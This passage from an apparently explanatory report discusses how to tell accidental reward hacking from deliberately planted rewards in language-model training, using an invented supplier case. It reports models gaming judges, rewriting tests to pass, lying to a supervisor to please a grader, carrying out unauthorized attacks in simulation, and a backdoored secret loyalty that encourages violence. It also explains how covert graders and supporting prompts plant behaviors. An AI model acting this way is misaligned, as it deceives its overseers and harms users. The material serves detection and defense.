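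Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same problem on questions outside the training set. Every 20 steps they scored the policy with the training judge, again GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score kept climbing, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would not explain the divergence, because the two scores would then move together.

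By the end of training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. The researchers reduced the damage by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. Peak scores hardly changed, but the later decline was smaller, and the largest model's late science score was up to 7 points higher. They suggest that a criterion is easier to exploit when it counts toward the reward at every step, but they offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains the result.

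The two studies aren't fully independent. Researchers at Scale AI led both, and both used training rubrics from the same collection and GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Still, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because it appeared in two subjects and in policies ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

### When the rubric is at fault

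A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. In an example from *RubricArmor*, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

The same problem affected the strong-judge medical run in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

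A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on whether the content was true or on avoiding something undesirable. It is much easier to list facts that a good answer should include than to list all the ways an answer can go wrong. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain.

The delivery-terms criterion in the Norvane case would be an ordinary rubric flaw. It rewards an answer for stating exact terms, whether or not the supplier is a good choice. A stronger judge would award the same credit because the answer does state the terms, so the lab would learn little by comparing two judges with the same rubric. It would need someone to assess the recommendations without the rubric.

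Language models now write many rubrics, and they make such mistakes without anyone asking them to. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write rubrics for 150 tasks whose question called for a conclusion that the evidence couldn't support. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims that the evidence didn't support. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

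One task required a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", apparently treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug had no chance of working. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no number scored 36.

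That criterion would look very suspicious to someone searching for tampering, because it rewards a specific false claim. But a model wrote it when given the evidence and a neutral prompt asking for a rubric. A criterion that rewards one specific wrong answer can therefore be accidental.

The 8% to 26% range shouldn't be read as the share of real rubrics that a policy would exploit. The attacking model could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually gets only a score. The measured rate also depended heavily on which model checked the answers for unsupported claims. For the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the checker. These tasks were unusually hard, but the spread is large enough to make any single figure doubtful.

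Rubric quality also varies by chance. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of those hard tasks. On 27 of the 45 tasks, only some of the six were exploitable. One bad rubric among several sound ones from the same author is therefore weak evidence that somebody deliberately made it exploitable.

### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

Some behavior looks designed because the policy is reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on what it thinks its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues measured this tendency with invented documents that set the grader's preference against an authority's. If the documents had reported only that the grader liked a certain coding style, the model might have adopted that style because it assumed the user liked it too, or because it had just read a lot about it. To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please the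 user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each model's results favored the party it had been trained to please.

In the o3 checkpoints, the tendency extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents had described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task, while an early checkpoint's honesty depended on this only slightly. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

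In another 2026 experiment, developers deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it then carried out serious unauthorized attacks to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never did so. In tests without a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared well behaved. This was one model under extreme conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how often cheating generalizes this way in normal training.

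A model can come to act differently when it sees signs of grading because it has learned that pleasing graders earns reward, even if nobody chose those signs as a cue. An investigator could easily mistake them for a planted trigger, meaning a feature of the input that someone chose to switch the behavior on.

Højmark and colleagues point out that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about its grader. The policy in the Norvane case could likewise have drifted toward using the name simply because answers with it scored higher.

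The Norvane lab can use the uplift to see how much of the policy's preference for Norvane reward-seeking could explain. If the judge and rubric from the training run give no extra credit for Norvane, and the policy favors it only when a task looks graded, the policy may be acting on a mistaken belief about its grader. In that case, there might be no planted reward. If the judge does add 0.10 for Norvane, the lab still has to explain why the judge does so.

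### What an empty public record would show

The cases that labs and researchers explain publicly can make accident seem even more likely than it is. OpenAI traced its creature words to a reward it designed itself, and Su's inflated quiz scores came from a judge that anyone could have used. Even if nobody had ever publicly confirmed that a vendor or an employee planted a behavior through a grader, that would not show that it rarely happens.

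Even a record with no known plants would only weakly support that conclusion. If investigators recognize one plant in ten, the probability that they would miss all of five separate plants is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten plants it is still 35%, and it falls below 5% only with 29 or more. If investigators recognized half of all plants, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. The strength of this evidence therefore depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody can calculate without knowing about the plants that investigators missed.

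The calculation also treats each detection as independent. If one person planted all five behaviors using the same method, investigators might find either all of them or none, in which case the chance of finding none would be 90%, the same as for a single planted behavior.

The public would probably hear about only a small share of planted behaviors. To confirm a case publicly, a lab would have to notice the behavior, trace it to a reward, connect the reward to a person, find evidence of intent, and choose to publish. If labs recognized one plant in five and disclosed half of those, the public would hear about one in ten. A lab can also stop early, fix the criterion, and quietly drop the vendor. It loses little by telling the public about goblins, but accusing a supplier of sabotage could lead to a lawsuit and would mean admitting that its own checks had failed.

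Research on reward hacking doesn't fill this gap, because it generally covers how a grader failed and not why someone wrote it that way. For example, if someone had planted a vague criterion in the rubric collection, expecting the judge to be lenient about it, Mahmoud and colleagues would have put the resulting errors in the same categories as errors from any other criterion. If the planted criterion had been clear and the judge had applied it correctly, it would not have affected their exploitation rate.

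### How far the presumption goes

The evidence supports assigning a low prior probability to deliberate planting. Rubrics and judges fail often, they fail in similar ways across subjects and models, and policies learn to exploit those failures on their own. A lab that treated every exploited judge as possible sabotage would spend most of its time investigating honest mistakes and would probably accuse innocent people.

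How low the prior should be depends on what the grader rewarded. Nearly all the accidents described above favored a style or type of content, such as length, headers, completeness or an empty opener. None of these studies measured how often an accidental flaw favors a particular company. The delivery-terms criterion shows how that could happen, but an investigator can't assume that graders reward Norvane by accident as often as they reward long answers. Accidents that favor one supplier are presumably rarer, but such plants are rare too, so the lab needs to compare the two rates.

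The presumption also doesn't justify closing a case because the behavior resembles a known bias. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten accidental flaws and six in ten plants would resemble a bias in the published catalogs. Finding a resemblance would then raise the odds of an accident relative to a plant by a factor of only 1.5. It would be stronger evidence if people who plant rewards avoided known biases, but they have good reasons to use them. The judge's response to a known bias is predictable, the edit can be small, and the planter has an innocent explanation ready if anyone asks.

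Someone who wanted to favor Norvane could add the delivery-terms criterion without naming the company, knowing that only Norvane's catalog entry would satisfy it. The judge would credit the detail just as it would if a careful, honest contractor had written the same sentence.

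## What a planted reward needs before a model will learn it

Suppose someone did write the delivery-terms criterion to help Norvane. It would have no effect on training unless the policy sometimes wrote answers that met it, because reinforcement learning makes an answer more or less likely only after the policy has produced it. To plant a behavior, a person therefore needs both a grader that rewards it and a reason for the behavior to occur during training. That reason often lies in the tasks, so investigators can look for it there.

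### Rewards for rare behavior

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common version of the training cycle described earlier, the policy learns only from score differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. It can therefore learn to prefer Norvane only from mixed groups, where at least one answer names it and at least one doesn't. If no answer names Norvane, the 0.10 uplift doesn't affect any score, and if all of them do, every score rises equally, leaving the differences unchanged.

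If the policy names Norvane with probability p in every answer, and each group has N answers, then

share of mixed groups = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

If the policy names Norvane in 12% of its answers and each group has eight answers, 64% of groups are mixed, or about 3,200 out of 5,000. If it named Norvane only once in 10,000 answers, about 0.08% of groups would be mixed, or about four out of 5,000. The effect of four mixed groups would probably be too small to distinguish from random differences between answers.

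An average rate can hide large differences between prompts. The policy might reach 12% by naming Norvane in 48% of its answers to a quarter of the prompts and in none of the rest. Only about 25% of groups would then be mixed. The lab should therefore measure the starting rate for each task.

This limit applies beyond judges. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) cites growing evidence that current training recipes may mostly amplify what the starting model can already do with modest probability. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many chances a model needs. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of puzzle games, so they knew exactly how often the models had seen each move. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed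 and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, a player who has seen the key fail twice should switch tools.

The researchers varied how often that switch appeared in the games, then trained the models further with a reward for winning. When it appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs the switch became even rarer, because the key still usually worked and kept earning reward.

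The researchers could predict which runs would learn the switch from a number they could calculate before training, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance of learning the switch, compared with 10% for 10 groups and 90% for 80. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, close to the 15.1 predicted from this number. Showing 400 problems eight times each instead of once also raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. An investigator should therefore count how often training used each task as well as how many tasks the vendor delivered.

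The threshold of 35 applies only to these models, which had at most 85 million parameters, and to a win-or-loss reward. A judge's bonus is a small part of a noisy score, so the policy would probably need more mixed groups to learn to favor Norvane. Four mixed groups look like far too few, but 3,200 should still be plenty.

The experiment also showed that a behavior can spread beyond the tasks on which it was learned. In most runs, the policy learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. Customers might therefore notice a model favoring Norvane in tasks quite different from the ones that taught it to do so.

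### The same bonus on different tasks

In their CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues show how much the tasks matter when a language model does the judging. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. On each dataset they tried the 0.5 bonus described earlier with four features, one per run. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature produced reward hacking.

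| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Polite closing | not given | never |
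| HealthBench | Fixed format | not given | never |

The policy exploited the bonus for polite closings faster than any other bonus on HealthBench, but never exploited it on VerInstruct. The model could write such closings, and did so in 98.67% of trials when the researchers asked for them directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the closings were too rare in answers to the VerInstruct tasks for the policy to find the bonus, and that it might have done so with much longer training. They did not test this hypothesis by training for longer, but it fits the puzzle results well.

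They also looked at whether each feature tended to appear in good answers. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, they calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer was successful if its ordinary rubric score exceeded 0.5. For self-praise on VerInstruct, the ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Lower ratios went with later onsets. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training strengthens a feature that tends to accompany good answers, but does little to strengthen one that doesn't.

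That is plausible, but six runs are thin evidence, and the two self-praise runs account for much of the pattern. The researchers also reran two of the combinations with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the pattern held, but their figures don't really support that. With the smaller bonus, the format feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet the model began hacking later (step 316 against step 133). The larger bonus gave the same reversal. The model also produced the format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, which may have caused some of the delay.

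The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start earlier, but the start moved only from step 316 to step 262 for the format feature, compared with step 133 to step 70 for the word feature.

Wang and colleagues weren't studying intent, but their timing results are a further reason to infer little about it from a training curve. How soon hacking starts seems to depend on how common the feature is, how it relates to good answers and how hard it is to write, and none of these depends on why the reward exists.

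A late, sudden rise can occur even if the grader never changed. Self-praise earned the bonus from the first step of training, but the policy didn't begin to exploit it on either dataset until at least step 460. If Norvane's share started to climb at step 460, the lab should still check whether the grader changed around then.

A lab can at least find out cheaply when the rise began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking without seeing the hidden bonus. The better version placed the start inside the researchers' reference window in four of the six runs and missed the window by five and six steps in the other two. It cost about five cents per run.

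### Supporting prompts

Someone planting a reward has a reason to influence the tasks as well as the grader. Supporting prompts are training tasks that lead the policy to produce the behavior the grader rewards. They would be especially useful to an outsider such as a vendor, who can't control the lab's group size or how many times it repeats each task.

*Insider Training*, a 2025 preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research program LASR Labs, tested a reward of this kind together with supporting prompts. It has not been peer reviewed. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model, with three graders at once. The first rewarded short answers, the official purpose of the training. The second covertly rewarded praise of a target, either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the bird), and gave a neutral score to answers that didn't mention it. The third rewarded coherent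 writing.

The 500 training prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. Only 2.2% of Alpaca's samples mention the UK and 0.1% mention turkeys, so a random set of 500 would have about 11 that mention the UK and perhaps one that mentions turkeys. The researchers replaced some of the prompts with supporting ones to give the covert grader more to reward.

The attack succeeded when 25% of the prompts were supporting prompts that the researchers had written. It also succeeded for the UK when 50% were supporting prompts they had picked from Alpaca, which had too few suitable prompts about turkeys. When asked to choose between the target and an alternative, such as another country, the model chose the target about 20% of the time before training and more than 40% of the time after 120 steps. When the researchers asked it to name its favorite animal or country in one word,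 training with the covert grader clearly increased mentions of turkeys but not of the UK.

Supporting prompts can look so ordinary that a reviewer reading them one at a time would have no reason to object to any of them. One of the written prompts asked for the best brand of British shortbread, and another asked for help with a story about a naval officer in a storm off the British coast. The prompts from Alpaca included a request for a chart of European populations and a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter film.

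The attack lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The researchers had required an attack to preserve general ability because a lab would notice a decline, and it would surely notice one this large. But the lab might not suspect a plant. Training for very short answers could have caused part of the drop, and the lab would probably attribute it to a bad run.

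The covert grader was also easy to find, because its instructions openly told the judge to score how much love an answer expressed for the target. The experiment shows that a model can learn an official goal and a covert one in the same training run. It did not test whether a reward hidden in an ordinary-looking rubric would work as well, though the rubric edits that passed validation in Ding and colleagues' work suggest that one could be hidden.

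### What filters catch

Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the supporting prompts before training. One filter used a language model to look for suspicious themes. Another looked for words that were unusually frequent compared with a clean dataset. A semantic filter flagged prompts that were consistently closer in meaning to other prompts in the suspect set than to the clean data.

The semantic filter caught 68% of the 125 supporting prompts in the written turkey set and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean prompts. It caught only 6% of the 125 supporting prompts in the written UK set, and none of the filters caught more than 11% of them. This is probably because a cluster of questions about turkeys stands out in a general collection, while questions about Britain are common enough to blend in.

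When the researchers retrained the models after filtering, the preference for the target fell in nearly every case. For the UK, however, removing a random 10% of the prompts instead lowered the preference about as much. Random removal leaves the share of supporting prompts roughly unchanged, so it shouldn't have weakened the attack. Draganov and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out ordinary variation between training runs as the cause. The filters did consistently better than random removal for turkeys, where they caught more of the supporting prompts.

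With the written UK prompts, the model chose the UK 31% of the time after prompts were removed at random as a control, and 14% of the time after filtering with the language model. But the filter had caught only about nine of the 125 supporting prompts (7%), and it is hard to see how removing so few could have made so much difference. If the Norvane lab deletes suspicious tasks and retrains, it will need the same kind of random control.

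The filters can also flag clean data. The researchers set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean prompts, then applied it to a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind that labs use to teach models to refuse. The filter flagged 77.6% of them because their purpose made them unusual. A set of purchasing tasks would have the same problem. It would mention suppliers, invoices and lead times far more often than general instructions do, so Norvane's name would be one anomaly among hundreds. The lab should compare the vendor's batch with other purchasing tasks instead.

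### Whether the tasks and the grader fit too well

The more useful test is therefore whether the tasks and the grader fit each other in a way that the stated purpose does not explain. Looking only for odd tasks or only for an odd criterion is not enough.

The stated purpose matters because some fit between the tasks and the rewarded behavior is inevitable. A policy can't learn a behavior from a grader if the behavior never occurs in training. So whenever a policy has exploited its judge, the tasks must sometimes have led it to do what the judge rewarded, whether the reward was planted or accidental. For example, medical conversations probably invite polite closings, but nobody selected the HealthBench prompts to support a bonus for them. If the Norvane lab finds only that the vendor's tasks sometimes led the policy to recommend Norvane, it can't tell from that whether the vendor intended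 that result.

To look for more than that, the lab should first use the contract or specification to write down what the tasks were meant to teach. It should then count how often each supplier appears in the task files and compare those counts with purchasing tasks from another source. It should also run the policy from before reinforcement learning on both sets of tasks, to see whether it names Norvane unusually often on the vendor's.

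Suppose the lab had ordered 600 tasks on general office and warehouse supplies. Most suppliers appear in about 150 task files, but Norvane appears in 420. Norvane's catalog entry is also the only one with exact delivery terms, and the rubric rewards them. Each of these facts would look harmless alone, but together they give the policy many chances to recommend Norvane and a higher score when it does. An order for general purchasing advice doesn't explain why one supplier should have both advantages.

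This coincidence may be more likely than it seems, because vendors often sell tasks and graders together, and the same contractor may write both. Someone who used Norvane's catalog as a handy source of realistic detail could easily put Norvane in most of the tasks and then write a criterion based on what the catalog contained. Suppose one batch in 50 overrepresents a single supplier this strongly by accident, and one rubric in 50 happens to favor that same supplier. If these accidents were independent, they would coincide in one batch out of 2,500. If they shared a source like the catalog, they might coincide in nearly one batch out of 50.

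The lab therefore needs to know who wrote the tasks, who wrote the rubric and what they worked from. A shared source is an innocent explanation for the fit between the tasks and the rubric. If two people worked separately from different material, the fit would be much more surprising, and the lab should check whether anyone later had access to both the tasks and the rubric.

The test also works better for some behaviors than for others. The policy already named Norvane in 12% of its answers, which would be enough to produce mixed groups in most of its training. Someone planting the reward would not have needed supporting prompts, so an ordinary set of tasks wouldn't rule out planting. If the policy had named Norvane only once in 10,000 answers, something would have had to make the name more common before the reward could have much effect. The lab could probably learn a good deal about how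 the behavior arose by identifying that cause.

The lab should be careful about calling a behavior absent, though. If none of 1,000 sampled answers names Norvane, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 119 of 5,000 groups of eight would be mixed, which might be enough for the policy to learn from.

The same reasoning applies to a backdoored judge, which gives its extra reward only when a trigger is present. The trigger and the behavior would have to occur together during training.

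### Ordinary reasons for a close fit

The most common innocent explanation is probably the topic. If the lab ordered tasks about a product whose market Norvane dominates, Norvane would appear in most of them, and a sensible rubric might reward details that only the market leader publishes. A vendor might also have built the whole batch from one client's purchasing records. The lab should check who chose the topic. If its own staff specified the product before hiring the vendor, the topic explains the fit fairly well. If the vendor proposed it, the explanation is weaker, because a vendor can influence which companies the policy will write about by choosing the topic.

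Some developers also make rare behavior occur as a normal part of training. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) describes such a method for instructions that a policy seldom follows correctly. The developers first collect a few successful answers and fine-tune the policy on them, so that reinforcement learning has something to reward. If the policy can't produce a valid answer, they add a line to the prompt telling it to focus on that instruction first.

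Such a line is an ordinary training aid in this method, though an investigator who found one in a vendor's task files, next to a criterion that rewarded the same behavior, might reasonably suspect a plant. An instruction for the policy to consider delivery terms could also be a training aid, but an instruction to consider Norvane would be much harder to explain unless the buyer had asked for it.

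The behavior can also come from fine-tuning before the policy encountered the vendor's tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which a model could find the right expression or cheat, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. When they trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

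They then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, and those examples passed too. The cheating examples made up 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

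After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Most started to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. In separate tests that kept the size of the fine-tuning set constant, models started cheating earlier when a higher share of the examples showed cheating.

Nobody had planted these examples. A lab that looked only at the reinforcement learning stage would have seen the model suddenly learn a behavior it had shown almost no sign of, and might have blamed whoever supplied the tasks or the test. The form of the cheating was a better clue to its source. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without them, changed the target number to one it could reach.

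The Norvane lab should therefore search its own fine-tuning data for the supplier's name and for the phrases the policy tends to use when it recommends Norvane. It should also compare the recommendation rate before and after fine-tuning, using enough samples to detect a small change. If the name came from the lab's own data, the vendor's tasks may have had little to do with introducing it, but the lab would still need to explain why the grader rewarded it.

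## Testing whether the reward favors a particular target

Most of the accidental biases described so far favor a style of answer, such as a long or flattering one, rather than a particular party. Someone who plants a reward takes a risk and usually wants something in return, so a planted reward should tend to benefit somebody. If a judge favors one supplier over its rivals for no good reason, that is some evidence of a plant, but the evidence is weaker the more often accidents have the same effect.

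### The substitution test

To find out whether a reward favors a target, the lab holds an answer fixed, changes only the name in it, and has the judge score it again. For each name it computes

uplift of a name = average over answers of (score with the name − score with a neutral placeholder)

The lab might take 200 recommendations from the training run and replace the supplier's name with "the supplier." It then replaces "the supplier" with Norvane and with each of 20 alternatives, one name at a time. The alternatives should sell the same goods, be about as well known, and have names of similar length and origin, because otherwise the test might only measure how famous the suppliers are.

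In the invented case, suppose Norvane gains 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, while the 20 matched names have a median gain of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.5. Norvane's advantage over a typical rival is then 1.1 points, or 0.11 on the zero-to-one scale used in training, which is enough to account for the 0.10 uplift the lab found there.

If the judge treated all 21 names alike, Norvane would have a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, of ranking first. That figure would be no evidence that the judge favors Norvane if the lab had screened all 21 names and picked Norvane because it ranked first, since some name has to. Even a much lower probability would be weak evidence if the lab had screened enough names.

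Training selected Norvane in a similar way, even though the lab didn't. The lab became suspicious because the policy had drifted toward Norvane, and a policy drifts toward whatever its judge overrates. If the judge had small, harmless quirks about all 21 names, training would tend to amplify the name with the highest uplift, and that name would then rank first in the lab's test. Norvane's rank therefore helps confirm the trace but is weak evidence of intent.

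The size of the gap is more useful. Norvane's gain is more than twice the largest gain among the other 20 names. If all 21 gains came from similar accidental quirks, the largest would more likely lead by a small margin. But 20 names are too few to show whether, say, one supplier in 100 gains more than a point by accident.

The lab should also run the test with the names exchanged throughout the task, so that the rival's name appears on Norvane's entry in the supplier catalog. If the judge can see the catalog, changing the name only in the answer creates a mistake, because the answer then credits a rival with Norvane's delivery terms, and the judge may be right to mark that down. If the name Norvane still gains 1.3 points after the full exchange, the judge or the rubric is responding to the name. If the advantage moves to the rival's name, it comes from something in the catalog entry, most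 likely the delivery terms.

An explicit bonus for one company's name would be hard to explain innocently. There are many innocent reasons for a criterion that only one supplier happens to satisfy, but a careful person would also plant the reward this way. So the lab can't clear anyone just because the advantage moved with the catalog entry rather than the company's name.

### How much names affect ordinary judges

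To interpret a gain of 1.3 points, the lab needs to know how much names affect judges that nobody has tampered with. Popov (2026) measured something close to this in *Same Text, Different Filename*. He asked three current models to rate the writing in four texts of his own from 0 to 10. He varied only the filename, which was either neutral or attributed the text to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

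A typical label changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The largest difference between labels on a single text was 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The gains of Norvane's rivals look ordinary compared with these differences, but Norvane's gain is larger than any Popov found on these four texts. Norvane's gain is also an average over many answers, which makes it more unusual than a gap of the same size on one text. In a second study, with 90 texts written by language models and two more labels, Popov again found a label bias that depended on the text. However, an author's name may not affect a judge in the same way as a recommended supplier's name.

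The direction of the bias often changed from one text to another. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival chatbot, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Argon gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey on the exam answer and 0.35 less on the book extract. Popov estimates that bias that stayed the same across texts made up 57% of the variation for Sol, 19% for Sonnet and 62% for Argon, but warns that estimates from four texts aren't very reliable.

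The Norvane lab should therefore look at individual tasks as well as the average. If the judge just has a quirk about the name, Norvane will probably gain on some tasks and lose on others. A quirk would be a harder way to explain a gain on nearly every task, but an innocent criterion about delivery terms could also produce that pattern.

An average also doesn't show which scores produced it. Sonnet gave one of three scores in 76% of its replies, so a label mostly changed how often it gave each one. Similarly, Norvane's 1.3 points could come from one criterion worth 2.6 points that its answers pass in half of the tasks. In that case, the lab should read those tasks and that criterion closely.

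Computing the uplift separately for each criterion would also help. In the research-proposal experiment from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the author label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, even though the proposals were identical. A judge's general liking for a name may affect several criteria, while a planted criterion would probably produce most of the gain on a single one.

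The lab should run this test with the same prompt template and settings as in training. When Popov put the filename in the prompt, crediting the exam answer to Claude raised Sonnet's score from 3.56 to 4.25. In another setup, where Claude Opus ran the Sonnet judges, crediting the answer to Claude made almost no difference (5.57 against 5.58). When those judges opened the text as a file, the credit lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A lab that tested Norvane's name in an ordinary chat window could easily miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

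### How much drift ordinary editing causes

Some planted rewards have no named beneficiary. The rubric wordings that Ding and colleagues searched for didn't favor any company, but they lowered a judge's accuracy on one chosen type of question without lowering its benchmark score. The researchers call this effect rubric-induced preference drift.

To interpret such a drop, an investigator needs to know how much drift honest editing would cause. The closest comparison in the study used the same search procedure but tried only to improve the benchmark score. Another method generated random rubric variants within fixed constraints. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the other type of question, with Qwen3-14B as the judge.

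| Type of question | Accuracy with original rubric | Benchmark-only editing | Random variants | Deliberate search for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world helpfulness | 61.9% | −1.5 | −4.7 | −9.5 |
| Creative writing | 59.1% | −0.9 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Safety (RMB) | 82.6% | +2.4 | −2.4 | −27.9 |
| Safety (SafeRLHF) | 69.8% | −4.7 | −2.1 | −7.1 |

The random variants are not a good model of honest editing. From those that passed the benchmark, the researchers chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the other questions. The figures therefore show how much harm someone could do by choosing among ordinary-looking rubrics, without deliberately writing a harmful one. Two other methods in the study aren't good models of honest editing either, because they used examples from the targeted questions.

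The targeted questions may have influenced benchmark-only editing. According to the appendix, this method used no data from those questions during its search, but every method's final rubric was the candidate with the lowest accuracy on them. If benchmark-only editing's rubric was also chosen this way, the figures overstate the drift that honest editing would cause.

The researchers also gave the rubrics to two other judges. Across the three judges and four types of question, benchmark-only editing lowered accuracy in seven of the 12 combinations, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 8.1. The deliberate search lowered accuracy in all 12, by 2.1 to 27.9 points. A loss of three or four points on one type of question could therefore come from either kind of editing, but a loss of 20 points would be far larger than any that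 benchmark-only editing produced. The 12 results aren't independent, because the judges shared the same rubrics.

The drift carried over to models trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues had the judge label 20,000 pairs of answers of each type and trained policies directly on those preferences, without a reinforcement learning loop. Another model then compared policies trained with the edited and original rubrics, and chose the edited-rubric policy only 40.2% of the time on real-world questions and 41.7% on safety questions. The edited-rubric policies also did worse on the benchmark's own type of question, where the judge's accuracy had looked fine.

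Reading the rubrics would probably not have revealed the problem. In blind comparisons, human judges and two language models preferred the edited versions to the originals. One edited rubric told the judge to favor answers that "get straight to the point" and to penalize extra context. In the researchers' example, the policy learned to give one-word answers even when a short explanation would have been more useful.

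A substitution test would not flag that rubric, because it doesn't favor any name. Someone who only wanted to make a competitor's model worse could plant such a rubric and present it as a preference for brevity. Finding no favored target is therefore some evidence against a planted behavior meant to promote a company, but very little evidence against sabotage.

In these experiments, the labels the researchers flipped, rather than the rewriting model, determined the direction of the drift. The target of an edit may therefore be easier to find in the examples behind the rubric.

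If a contractor wrote the Norvane criterion from a list of supposed judge errors, the lab should ask for that list. If, say, 30 of its 40 corrections change the preferred supplier from a rival to Norvane, someone who knows the suppliers should check whether those 30 were right. If most were wrong, the lab should look into who compiled the list before suspecting the contractor.

### Searching without a suspect

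The Norvane lab already has a name to test. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, show how much harder the search is without one. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme actions, such as violence or sabotage, when a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician. Each model did so in about 70% of new conversations of this kind, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

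The researchers then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty through prompts, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's reply. When the prompts didn't use the politician's name, none of the methods detected the loyalty in any of the trained models, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the prompts did use the name, the five methods together succeeded in only 3% to 6% of attempts on the three models. The best single result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

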